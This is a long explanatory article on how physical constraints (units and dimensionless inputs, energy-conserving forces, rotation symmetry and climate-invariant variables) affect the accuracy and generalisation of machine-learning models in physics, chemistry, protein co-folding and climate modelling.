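All of this depends on the list of inputs. If the pendulum is a table-tennis ball on a thread, the air slows it noticeably. The density of air, ρ, has the unit kg/m³, so ρL³/m is dimensionless and the mass matters again. If the list omits ρ, the network can't represent any effect of mass, however much data it trains on. A simple check, much like turning the molecules, is to hang two different masses from equal threads. If their periods differ, the list lacks another quantity with kilograms in its unit.

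Several products of the inputs often have the same units as the answer. An energy could be a spring's stiffness times a length squared, or a mass times gravitational acceleration times a length. The recipe doesn't determine which to use, and Villar and colleagues suggest training a model for each product and combining their predictions.

### Early experiments

Villar and colleagues tested the recipe on small simulated problems, which are demonstrations rather than evidence about large models. In the simplest, they tried to recover the formula for the energy H of a weight that swings on a spring. The inputs are its mass m, the spring's stiffness k and natural length L, gravity **g**, and the weight's position **q** and momentum **p**. Writing r for its distance from the pivot and p for the size of its momentum, and dividing the energy by kL², which is also an energy, gives

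$$\frac{H}{kL^2}=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p^2}{mkL^2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{r^2}{L^2}-\frac{r}{L}+\frac{1}{2}-\frac{m\,\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf q}{kL^2}$$

The right side has five dimensionless terms, counting the constant. A program that isn't given the formula has to pick these five out of all the products it could form. With powers no higher than 2 and some further restrictions, there are 187,500 such products, and only 286 of them are dimensionless.

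With the 286 terms, Villar and colleagues recovered the exact formula from 8,192 examples by ordinary least squares, and from 128 examples by LASSO, a fitting method that favours formulas with few terms. The full list of 187,500 was too long to test, so they added 500 randomly chosen products with units to the 286. Both methods then failed to find the right coefficients. This is weaker evidence for using units than it seems, because the correct formula was still available among the 786 terms, and 8,192 exact examples should be enough for least squares to find it. The failure may be partly numerical, since products of high and low powers can differ enormously in size.

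The harder problem was a double pendulum, with one weight on a spring hanging from another. From the starting state, a network had to predict the positions and momenta of both weights at 60 later times. Villar and colleagues compared a dimensionless network with a strong existing design that used the inputs with their units. Both were Hamiltonian networks, which learn the system's energy and derive the motion from it. They had 32 inputs each, the same number of weights and the same 30,000 training cases. The error runs from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 1:

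| Test cases | Ordinary network | Dimensionless network |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Everything with kilograms in its unit multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, stiffnesses and lengths from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 2 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

On familiar cases, the ordinary network was at least as accurate as the one that respects units, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. Respecting units was therefore not necessary for accuracy on these cases.

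The test with rescaled masses favours the dimensionless network by construction. Each test case multiplied both masses, both stiffnesses and both momenta by a single factor, which is equivalent to switching to a smaller unit of mass. The factor cancels in every dimensionless product, so the network received the same inputs as in the test on familiar cases. Villar and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the small rise in error from 0.0061 to 0.0089 to the error measure, which adds squared positions to squared momenta and so depends on the unit of mass.

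The new parameter ranges are a fairer test. In training, the ratio of the two masses was always between 0.5 and 2, but here it ranged from 0.2 to 5, so the dimensionless inputs were partly unfamiliar too. The dimensionless network's error rose about sevenfold but was still less than a quarter of the ordinary network's. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained on copies of the data in randomly chosen units (data augmentation). This training would teach the network the symmetry approximately and might have closed some of the gap.

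Villar and colleagues also tried a model of vegetation in dry regions, where plants grow in bands according to the available water. They used linear regression instead of a network to predict the average density of plants after 200 days from the model's 16 parameters. The mean squared error was 26.3 g²/m⁴ with the original parameters and their inverses, and 12.6 with 12 dimensionless products and their inverses. Some of that gain may come simply from giving a linear method products of parameters, which it can't form by itself.

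This example also shows that applying the theorem takes judgement and knowledge of the system. A litre is a thousandth of a cubic metre, so one could measure the water in cubic metres. Villar and colleagues kept litres as a separate base unit because, in this model, water volumes never convert into distances along the ground. Four independent units leave 12 products from 16 parameters, whereas three would have left 13.

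### Where the recipe fails

The most serious failure comes from missing constants. Around 1900, Max Planck was looking for a formula for the light that a hot body gives off at each wavelength. Villar and colleagues treat his problem as a learning task with four inputs: the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k_B, which relates temperature to energy. These have four independent units, so no dimensionless input remains. Only one combination has the unit of the answer, and the recipe can therefore produce only

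$$B=C\,\frac{c\,k_B T}{\lambda^4}$$

where C is a plain number. With C = 2, this is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which fits the data very well at long wavelengths and badly at short ones. For green light of 500 nanometres from a body at 5800 K, roughly the temperature of the sun's surface, it gives about 29 times too much light.

The list lacks Planck's constant h, whose unit is energy times time. Adding h allows the dimensionless input hc/(λk_BT), which the correct law depends on. Nobody could have put h on the list beforehand, because Planck introduced it to explain these data, and the recipe provides no way to discover such a constant. An ordinary network could have fitted the measurements without h, because it doesn't need its units to cancel.

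The failure is still informative, because if every formula with consistent units disagrees with good data, some quantity with units must be missing. Villar, Hogg and colleagues say that one benefit of imposing passive symmetries is that it can reveal such hidden quantities. The ordinary network fit the data well without the missing quantity, so its results would not have shown that anything was missing.

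Even when there are no unknown constants, somebody has to supply the correct unit of every input. The recipe also handles only unit conversions that multiply by a constant, so temperatures in Celsius must first be converted to kelvins. And there is little to gain in some tasks, such as image recognition, where all the inputs are pixel brightnesses with the same unit and nobody knows which physical quantities make something a picture of a kitten.

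The theory is weaker for units than for rotations. Elesedy and Zaidi proved in 2021 that building in a symmetry reduces a model's expected error under certain conditions. Take a quantity that doesn't depend on orientation, and data in which every orientation is equally likely. Let f be any predictor and let $\bar f$ be its average over all rotations of the input. Then

$$\text{error}(f)-\text{error}(\bar f)=\text{average of }(f-\bar f)^2\;\ge\;0$$

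where the errors are mean squared errors. Averaging can therefore never make the predictor worse, and it helps whenever f treats some orientations differently.

The proof requires a compact group, which roughly means that the possible changes form a bounded set, as rotations do. Scale factors are unbounded, since they run from zero to infinity. If every scale were equally likely, lengths from 1 to 10 m would have the same probability as lengths from 10 to 100 m, from 100 to 1000 m and so on. These probabilities could not add up to 1, so no dataset satisfies the condition. Villar and colleagues recover a version of the proof by replacing the scale factors with complex numbers of size 1, which form a circle, but no change of units multiplies a measurement by such a number.

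The remaining argument is more informal. There are fewer dimensionless inputs than original ones, and datasets that don't overlap in their original quantities often overlap in the dimensionless ones, as the Earth and Moon pendulums do. Villar and colleagues leave a rigorous result about such out-of-distribution cases to future work.

### Searching for the right dimensionless numbers

The pi theorem gives the number of dimensionless products a problem needs, but doesn't determine which ones to use. If A and B are dimensionless, so are AB, A²/B and infinitely many others. In principle, any complete set would work for a network, but an engineer usually wants to know which one or two products control the result, and identifying them requires data.

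BuckiNet, a network that Bakarji and colleagues published in 2022, learns the exponents as ordinary weights. The trick is that a weighted sum of logarithms becomes a product of powers when one exponentiates it:

$$\exp(a\ln x_1+b\ln x_2)=x_1^a\,x_2^b$$

Taking the logarithm of a length normally requires a reference length, as Koks showed. Here the choice of reference makes no difference if the exponents make the product dimensionless, because the extra factors cancel. BuckiNet encourages this with a penalty in the loss that grows as the units fail to cancel, but the penalty doesn't guarantee exact cancellation. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) adds that the products BuckiNet finds depend on the network's design and its random starting weights.

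Symbolic regression goes further and searches for a whole formula. Units help by ruling out candidates before they are compared with the data. A program looking for the period of a pendulum can discard L + g, which adds a length to an acceleration, along with every longer formula that contains it. AI Feynman (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) starts by using the units to replace the original variables with dimensionless ones. PhySO, a later program, applies them while it builds a formula, excluding any next symbol that would make the units inconsistent. Both programs share a weakness with the dimensionless networks, which is that if the list of inputs omits a constant with units that the right formula needs, the constraint rules out that formula too.

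Several newer methods choose dimensionless products by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Squaring or inverting a product doesn't change its mutual information with the output, so the ranking doesn't depend on which form of the product is used, unlike rankings based on the steepness of a fitted function. One of these methods, IT-π, which Yuan and Lozano-Durán published in 2025, also gives a lower limit on the prediction error that any model could achieve with a given set of products.

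Other work from 2025 deals with exponents that units can't determine. The friction in a rough pipe depends on two dimensionless numbers, the Reynolds number Re (which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity) and the roughness divided by the pipe's diameter. Measurements from different pipes fall on one curve only after one multiplies the friction by Re to the power ¼. Re has no unit, so checking units can't show which power to use. Barenet, by Sanfins and colleagues, and a network by Watanabe and colleagues both learn such exponents from data, but both need the dimensionless numbers as input.

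### AI Buckingham

Cheng and colleagues combine these steps in a system that starts from a description in ordinary language. A language model lists the quantities in the description and assigns their unit exponents. The system checks these against a database of 247 physical quantities and calculates the possible dimensionless products. Numerical tools then search for the exponents with the highest mutual information, remove variables that barely matter and round the exponents to simple fractions. The system can also divide the data into regimes, each with its own products.

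Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ten problems, mostly from fluid mechanics, and it largely recovered known results. In one, a conducting fluid flows through a square duct in a magnetic field. The six quantities allow two dimensionless products, but one was enough to predict the average speed in 483 simulations. The fitted exponents of the magnetic field and the electrical resistivity were −0.005 and 0.003, so the system dropped both. It arrived at an equivalent of h³ρ(dp/dx)/μ², where h is the width of the duct, ρ the density, μ the viscosity and dp/dx the pressure gradient. This is the usual scaling for viscous flow without a magnetic field. The pi theorem alone could not have removed the field, because a product containing it can also be dimensionless. The system removed it based on the data, so the result holds only for the range the simulations cover.

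Friction in rough pipes was a good test because the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld had already derived the answer from theory. From 414 measurements, the system found the factor Re^(1/4) and the product Re^(3/5)(r/D)^(4/5), where r is the pipe's roughness and D is its diameter. This product equals Goldenfeld's, Re^(3/4)(r/D), raised to the power 4/5.

For their main new result, Cheng and colleagues gave the system seven statistics for each of 104 rough surfaces, such as the average height of the bumps and how lopsided their distribution is. The system combined these into two products. A standard statistical model then predicted drag more accurately from the two products than from the original seven statistics, including on 21 surfaces it had not trained on.

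Units contributed little to this success, and the rest came from the data. Three of the seven statistics are lengths and the other four have no unit, so the pi theorem removes only one input and leaves six. The lopsidedness can also be negative, which doesn't suit fractional powers, so Cheng and colleagues added 2 to it. The rules about units allow this because lopsidedness is dimensionless, but they give no reason to do it. The two resulting products, with exponents such as 0.12 and −⅔, are dimensionless and useful, but they may have no simple meaning.

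For gas flowing fast along a wall, the system found a formula that brings the speeds in different flows onto one curve. Its average error was 1.94% close to the wall and 1.43% further out. A formula that Trettel and Larsson derived from physical assumptions had errors of 2.88% and 2.37%, and IT-π's had 5.51% and 2.81%. But the profiles used in the comparison came from the same two collections of simulations as the fitting data, which gives the fitted formula an advantage over the derived one.

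Some conclusions also depend on thresholds that Cheng and colleagues chose. In another pipe problem, they generated the data from known equations, in which friction at high Reynolds numbers depends on both the Reynolds number and the roughness. The system kept only the roughness, because a second product added some information, but less than the default threshold required. The system is also limited to products of powers, so it can't directly find a dimensionless number that contains a sum.

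### Can language models assign the dimensions?

Such a system depends entirely on the table of exponents, and Cheng and colleagues measured how reliably language models fill it in. They gave three small OpenAI models the ten problems in two wordings, the original and one that replaced the name of a quantity with a description of it. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 600 trials. A trial succeeded only if the model named the right quantities, gave every exponent correctly and passed a review, in which GPT-5 mini compared the answer with the database. After a failed review, the model could revise its answer once.

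| Model | Success before revision | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

GPT-5 mini, which dates from August 2025, rarely needed the second attempt. GPT-4o mini's large gain is partly due to GPT-5 mini, a stronger model that was given the definitions and reviewed its work. All three models are small, and the newest was a year old when the paper appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

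The models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time in one problem. Both it and GPT-4.1 mini sometimes made mistakes with the integral of squared speed over distance from a wall, ∫U² dy, whose unit is m³/s². They left out the metre that comes from dy or added a kilogram. In the magnetic field problem, GPT-5 mini interpreted the symbol η as magnetic diffusivity, which has the unit m²/s, instead of electrical resistivity. Its exponents were right for diffusivity, so the error was visible only from the definition of η in the database.

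## Physical constraints in models of molecules and of the climate

The experiments with dimensionless inputs were small, and respecting units required almost no extra computation. Scientists who model molecules train networks on datasets with up to billions of calculated values, and building some kinds of physical structure into these networks makes them much slower. Many developers have dropped that structure while others have kept it, so there is now some evidence about how much it helps.

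### Forces that come from an energy

The forces between atoms determine how a drug binds to a protein and how heat travels through a crystal. Chemists often calculate these forces with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that trains on DFT calculations and then replaces them. Its input is the position and chemical element of every atom.

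The force on an atom is minus the gradient of the potential energy E, so it points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest:

$$\mathbf F=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf r}$$

For example, a spring with energy ½kx² exerts a force of −kx. The units are consistent because energy divided by length is force. Chemists often give energies in electronvolts (eV) and forces in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), where an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ m.

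A conservative model outputs the energy, and software differentiates it to get the forces. A direct-force model has a separate output for the forces, and nothing ensures that they are consistent with the energy. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that differentiating typically makes a model two to three times slower to run and three times slower to train. Developers have good reason to want the faster method, because simulating a nanosecond in steps of a femtosecond takes a million force calculations.

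A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a particle moves under the force (−x, −y), which pulls it towards the origin like a spring. A network predicts this force with a small sideways error (−ey, ex), where e is a small number. On the unit circle, the error has size e and always points in the direction of counterclockwise travel. At the point (cos t, sin t), it is (−e sin t, e cos t), so over one full trip it does the work

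$$\oint \mathbf F\cdot d\mathbf r=\int_0^{2\pi} e\,(\sin^2 t+\cos^2 t)\,dt=2\pi e$$

The particle is back where it started and the spring force has done no net work, but the particle has gained energy from nothing. With e = 0.01, the predicted force is wrong by only 1% at every point, but a particle circling counterclockwise doubles its energy in about eleven trips, and one circling clockwise loses half its energy in the same time.

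No energy function has this force as its gradient, because the energy would need a different value after each return to the same point. Second derivatives give a quicker check. If both components of the force come from one energy, ∂Fₓ/∂y must equal ∂F_y/∂x, but here the error adds −e to the first and e to the second. Bigi and colleagues measure this mismatch with a number λ, which runs from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. In the spring example, λ is about 0.01. They measured 0.015 for Orb, a general-purpose direct-force model, so an error of this size is realistic.

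### What direct forces do to a simulation

Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of the same network on calculations for liquid water, one conservative and one direct. The direct version had a λ of only 0.004 and was somewhat less accurate, with an average force error of 24.8 meV/Å against 19.4 for the conservative version (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt).

They then simulated isolated water, whose total energy should stay constant. With the conservative version, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With the direct version, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (10⁻¹² s), enough to take it from room temperature past its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. With Orb, which had not been trained on this dataset, the water heated up roughly ten times faster than that.

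Simulations usually control such a drift with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold a chosen temperature, here 300 K. A gentle thermostat left the water about 13 K too hot with the direct version and 51 K too hot with Orb. A strong one brought both average temperatures to within half a degree of the target, but it disturbed the motion so much that the molecules in the direct version diffused about five times more slowly. Simulations then have to run longer to cover the same range of arrangements, which cancels the time saved by using direct forces.

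Another kind of thermostat acts only on the total kinetic energy and disturbs the motion less. With this thermostat, the water simulated with Orb had an average temperature of 301 K, but the hydrogen atoms were at about 336 K and the oxygen atoms at about 230 K. The two errors nearly cancelled in the average. Temperature describes a system in equilibrium, where both kinds of atom have the same average kinetic energy, so 301 K was not the water's temperature, even though it had the right unit and almost the right value. Bigi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in another model when they kept the total energy constant by rescaling the velocities at every step.

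Direct forces also make it harder to find a stable structure, which a program does by moving atoms along the forces until the forces vanish. If the forces do net work around a closed loop, they can push the atoms around it indefinitely. With small organic molecules and a strict stopping rule, the search succeeded 1% of the time with Orb and 92% and 94% of the time with two conservative models. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, though. For liquid water, the search succeeded 52% of the time with the direct version of the water network and 58% with the conservative version.

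More data should help, because the forces in the training data are conservative and a network that reproduced them perfectly would be conservative too. Bigi and colleagues expect the problems to become less severe as datasets grow. But developers can't train a network directly to conserve energy without a lot of extra computation. They can train it to handle rotations by adding rotated copies of the training data. Energy conservation, however, concerns how the forces change from one arrangement of atoms to the next, so no transformed copy of a single arrangement can demonstrate it. They could instead add λ to the loss, but computing it without approximations takes about 3N evaluations for N atoms, or 576 for a box of 64 water molecules.

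Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. They first trained a network on direct forces and then fine-tuned it to give conservative forces, which are derivatives of its energy. It reached the accuracy of a conservative network in about a third of the training time. In a simulation, direct forces can drive most of the steps while conservative forces correct the motion every eighth step. This gave almost the same results as a fully conservative simulation and was only about 20% slower than using direct forces alone. Correcting every sixteenth step made the simulation unstable.

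### Low test error and failed simulations

A lower error on test data does not always lead to better predictions of a material's properties. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) investigated whether energy conservation explains why. They built a conservative network called eSEN, changed one design choice at a time and retrained it. They then used each version to run 81 simulations, each covering 100 picoseconds, of inorganic materials unlike those in the training data.

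| Version of the network | Average force error (meV/Å) | Conserved energy in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Original eSEN | 43.96 | yes |
| Forces predicted directly | 43.62 | no |
| Maximum number of neighbours per atom | 44.11 | no |
| No smoothing at the distance cutoff | 44.69 | no |
| 512 functions to describe each distance, not 10 | 48.29 | no |
| A different type of distance function | 44.83 | yes |

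The version with direct forces had the lowest force error in this table, and it still failed. Anyone who chose between these networks by their force errors alone would have picked it. (On a second dataset, of organic molecules, the direct version was clearly less accurate, at 10.98 meV/Å against 6.36.)

The other three versions that failed do compute their forces from an energy, so conservative forces are necessary for energy conservation but not sufficient. The energy also has to vary smoothly. Suppose a network considers only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. A tiny movement can replace one neighbour with another, and the predicted energy jumps. The forces just before and after the movement contain no trace of the jump, so the simulation gains or loses that energy. Fu and colleagues cite a theorem about a common simulation method with time steps of Δt. After a total time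 T, the energy has drifted by at most

$$C\,\Delta t^2+C_N\,\Delta t^N\,T$$

Here N is the number of continuous, bounded derivatives the energy has, and C_N depends on how large those derivatives are. Only the second term grows with time, but it stays small if the energy is smooth enough for N to be large.

Smoothness also matters for calculating properties. To calculate how a crystal vibrates, a program displaces an atom slightly and divides the change in force by the displacement. With eqV2, a direct-force model, smaller displacements made the answer much worse, although they should improve it. The average error in vibrational entropy rose from 26 J/K/mol with displacements of 0.2 Å to 224 J/K/mol with displacements of 0.01 Å, because dividing by a tiny distance magnifies small errors in the force. The error for eSEN was 13 J/K/mol.

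The same direct-force model had scored 0.815 out of 1 on a benchmark for discovering stable materials, close to eSEN's 0.831. But its relative error in predicting how well materials conduct heat was 1.676, while eSEN's was 0.340. Among the models that conserved energy in simulations, those with lower test errors tended to predict such properties better, but test error was a poorer guide for the other models. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers can rely on test errors once a model has passed the simulation test. That seems reasonable, although they checked it only on a limited set of published models and on variants of their own network.

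Whether a model needs a link between force and energy to be accurate depends on the task. Direct-force models, which lack that link, still led several major benchmarks in early 2025, and they may be just as good when a chemist needs the forces for one arrangement of atoms. But a simulation combines the results of perhaps a million predictions, so small errors add up if they consistently add energy or consistently remove it.

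### Rotations and the case for scale

Energy conservation constrains how a model's predicted energy and forces relate to each other, and both have known units and meanings. It does not constrain the activations inside the network, though rotation symmetry often does. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it, and designers can guarantee that a model's predictions behave this way by making every layer respect rotations. Some of the activations then rotate with the molecule, as the positions of its atoms do. These activations still have no unit, but they change by a fixed rule when someone describes the same molecule along different axes, much as a length changes by a fixed rule when converted from metres to centimetres.

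AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a prominent case against building physical constraints into a model. It is a co-folding model, meaning it predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. Its designers dropped several specialised parts of the previous version, such as a separate frame of reference for each amino acid. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AlphaFold 3 team found no benefit in equivariant designs and used data augmentation instead. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 Å of their true position on a standard test, compared with 38% for the previous best model.

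The argument for this approach is that a network with enough examples can learn a symmetry by itself, so developers would do better to use their computing time on more data or a larger network than on enforcing the symmetry. Bigi and colleagues largely accept this for rotations. Their water network has no built-in rotation symmetry, and they cite earlier work in which breaking this symmetry had a negligible or easily controlled effect on physical predictions. A user can also check whether a network breaks the symmetry by rotating the input and comparing the outputs.

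Brehmer and colleagues give a reason why building in the symmetry might still help at large scale. An equivariant network can represent only functions that respect the symmetry, so training has fewer functions to search through and could take fewer steps, even with unlimited data.

They tested this on simulated objects that fall and collide. Given the objects' positions at two moments, a network had to predict their positions at the next. The data came from 400,000 scenes with three to ten objects each. They compared an ordinary transformer with one of similar design that respects rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Both received the direction of gravity as an input, because otherwise the symmetry would not have held, as with the protein in the upside-down test tube.

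The error of both networks fell steadily as Brehmer and colleagues increased the number of arithmetic operations C used in training. With the best choice of network size for each C, the fitted errors were

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one. By the first formula, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its error, so the equivariant network's advantage is large in theory.

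In practice it could be much smaller. The operation counts are idealised, and Brehmer and colleagues found that networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time. Their equivariant network, which involves many small operations, made particularly poor use of the hardware. The fitted curves also approach each other slowly and would cross near 10²⁷ operations. The two exponents are far too uncertain for this crossing point to be a prediction, but it shows that experiments up to 10¹⁹ operations can't determine which design is better for the largest models, which already used about 10²⁵ operations in 2024.

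When data were scarce, the equivariant network did much better than an ordinary network trained on the same examples. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network could train on the examples thousands of times, each time in a new orientation. This makes it more likely that copies of the data in random units would have helped the ordinary network with the double pendulum, since developers can easily change the units of any example, just as they can rotate it.

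Even the ordinary network in this comparison had some physical structure. It treated the objects' surface elements as an unordered set, and its final step moved each object as a rigid body. Brehmer and colleagues report that enforcing rigidity improved accuracy substantially. So the experiment compares more structure with less and doesn't test whether a network could do without any.

### Altered binding sites

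AlphaFold 3 may be accurate because it has learned how molecules attract and repel each other, or because it recognises proteins similar to those in its training data. Masters and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing proteins so that a bound molecule should no longer fit. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

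Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged parts of the enzyme hold it in place. In three separate tests, Masters and colleagues replaced all eleven amino acids that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, and finally with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible.

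With glycine, all four models put ATP in its usual place, even though most of what had held it there was gone. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put ATP entirely within the site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The dissimilar amino acids also made little difference to where the models put ATP. Because CDK2 was in the training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the test with a different bound molecule on MEK1, an enzyme that was not in the training data. Three of the models again kept the molecule in almost the same position throughout. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered enzyme.

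To find out what should have happened, they ran physics-based simulations of the altered molecules. These gave the following probabilities that ATP stays bound to CDK2:

| Binding site | Probability of staying bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| All glycine | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Unlike amino acids | 0.00 |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because ATP would often stay bound anyway. The other two changes are much better tests, and the models did badly on them.

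The simulations also complicate a test in which Masters and colleagues changed the bound molecule instead of the protein. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which removed its ability to form the hydrogen bonds that hold it in an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the site after the first methyl group, and Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound with a probability of 0.81, and the probability fell to 0.06 only after the second was added. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the molecule out gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to react.

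Replacing the negative part of ATP with positively charged groups should have made the enzyme's positive charges repel the molecule, and the simulations showed no binding. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the binding site once it had three positive charges, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed. Some of the models therefore respond to charge, but much less than the physics requires.

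Masters and colleagues also applied the three changes to 285 known complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. More than half of the molecules that it had placed correctly stayed in the same position. AlphaFold 3's confidence score for each prediction gave little warning of this error. Among predictions with a score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original position after the changes, compared with 78% without any change.

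Missing physics may not be the only cause. Most of these models also receive the sequences and structures of related proteins, which a program finds by searching databases. Masters and colleagues point out that after a few changes to the binding site, the search probably returns the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same. A co-folding model also has to put the molecule somewhere, and can only indicate that it doesn't bind by moving it elsewhere or reporting low confidence. Still, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that these models' accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to their training data, whichever measure of success one uses.

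Building in rotation symmetry wouldn't correct these mistakes, because an equivariant network could still put ATP in a blocked site and would then make the same mistake in every orientation. The models lack a reliable account of energy, which would rule out overlapping atoms and attraction between like charges. Masters and colleagues want future models to include these principles. Until then, they advise checking important predictions with physics-based simulations.

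### Inputs that keep their meaning in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 km across. Storms and clouds are smaller than that, so a model needs a separate rule for how they heat, cool, moisten or dry each cell. Researchers now train neural networks to provide this rule, using detailed simulations that resolve individual storms. This is difficult because the networks will have to work in a warmer climate than the one they were trained on.

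Humidity shows why it is hard to apply a network trained on one climate to a warmer one. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Suppose the air in some place holds 15 g/kg and could hold at most 20 g/kg, so its relative humidity is 75%. The maximum rises by about 7% per kelvin, so after 4 K of warming it is 1.07⁴ = 1.31 times as high, or 26.2 g/kg. If the relative humidity is still 75%, the specific humidity is now 19.7 g/kg. In the cooler climate, air with that much vapour would have been almost saturated, and a network trained on that climate would treat it as such, although the air is no closer to forming a cloud than before.

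Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replace such inputs with variables whose range changes little as the climate warms. They replace specific humidity with relative humidity. They replace the temperature at each height with the buoyancy that air rising from near the surface would have at that height, which indicates whether a storm can grow. They also divide the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface by how far the air near the surface is from saturation, which leaves a number that depends mainly on the wind and the density of the air.

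The three new variables are more closely connected than the original ones to the process that the network has to predict, so a given value has roughly the same consequences in a cold climate as in a warm one. This is different from making the inputs dimensionless. Specific humidity is a mass divided by a mass, so it is already dimensionless, and the pi theorem gives no reason to change it. Relative humidity is also dimensionless, but it compares the vapour with the most that the air could hold at that temperature. The buoyancy has a unit, m/s².

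Beucler and colleagues tested this with simulations of an Earth-like planet and of a planet covered by ocean. In the cold version of each planet, the surface was 4 K cooler than in a reference climate similar to today's, and in the warm version it was 4 K warmer. The gap between cold and warm is therefore 8 K, over which the maximum humidity rises by about 72%. These are the mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴:

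| Trained on | Tested on | Original inputs | Climate-invariant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | 172 | 169 |
| Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 2167 | 422 |
| Warm ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 362 | 355 |
| Warm ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | 386 | 199 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Warm Earth-like planet | 709 | 292 |
| Cold ocean planet | Cold Earth-like planet | 1098 | 297 |
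| Cold Earth-like planet | Cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 |

The choice of inputs made almost no difference in the training climate, so a test there would not have revealed the problem. On the warm ocean planet, the network with the original inputs was much worse than a simple linear regression, whose error was 759. The network with climate-invariant inputs did almost as well as one trained on the warm planet. Relative humidity accounted for most of the gain, reducing the error in the tropics by a factor of five to ten.

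The new inputs gave mixed results when the planet changed instead of the temperature. They greatly reduced the error in going from the ocean planet to the Earth-like one. Beucler and colleagues got an even lower error (258) by keeping the original inputs and adding two general techniques against overfitting, and the lowest (224) by combining these techniques with the new inputs. In the opposite direction, the new inputs made the error larger, so although they suit a change in temperature, they don't help with every kind of unfamiliar data.

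Enforcing conservation laws did not solve this problem. Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier network that made large errors in a climate 4 K warmer than its training data. A version that conserved quantities such as energy to within the computer's precision made similar errors. A network can conserve energy exactly and still predict heating at the wrong height. The molecular models needed a different remedy because their inputs were adequate but their forces were inconsistent with the energy.

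Some networks have worked well in a warmer climate with ordinary inputs. Beucler and colleagues mention one for ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms. Both relied heavily on velocities, which change little as the climate warms.

Climate-invariant inputs helped even when the training data included warm examples. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on data from both the cold and the warm ocean planet, these inputs still gave lower errors in about 95% of the comparisons, and the results depended less on which examples were in the training set. The networks were also easier to interpret, because the predicted heating at one height depended mostly on conditions near the same height. With the original inputs, it depended on temperature and humidity throughout the lower atmosphere, partly because conditions at different heights tend to vary together.

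All of these tests compare a network's predictions with stored simulation data, so they don't show whether a climate model would remain stable with the network running inside it, where each prediction affects the next input. Experts also had to choose the new variables, and a choice that suits one process may not suit another. *CERA* (2025), which compares a later method with the inputs of Beucler and colleagues, leaves out heating by radiation because it isn't clear in advance that radiation should have the same climate-invariant inputs as clouds and rain.

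## What models of planetary motion learn when the physics is left out

Beucler and colleagues had to choose relative humidity and buoyancy by hand. This would be unnecessary if a network that predicted well enough learned to compute the useful quantities on its own. Planetary motion is a good test of whether that happens, because physicists have long known which quantities are useful.

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well, but they were no help with anything except orbits. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

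$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the sun's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. So there are at least two ways to predict an orbit accurately, and one of them, continuing an ellipse, doesn't require calculating a force.

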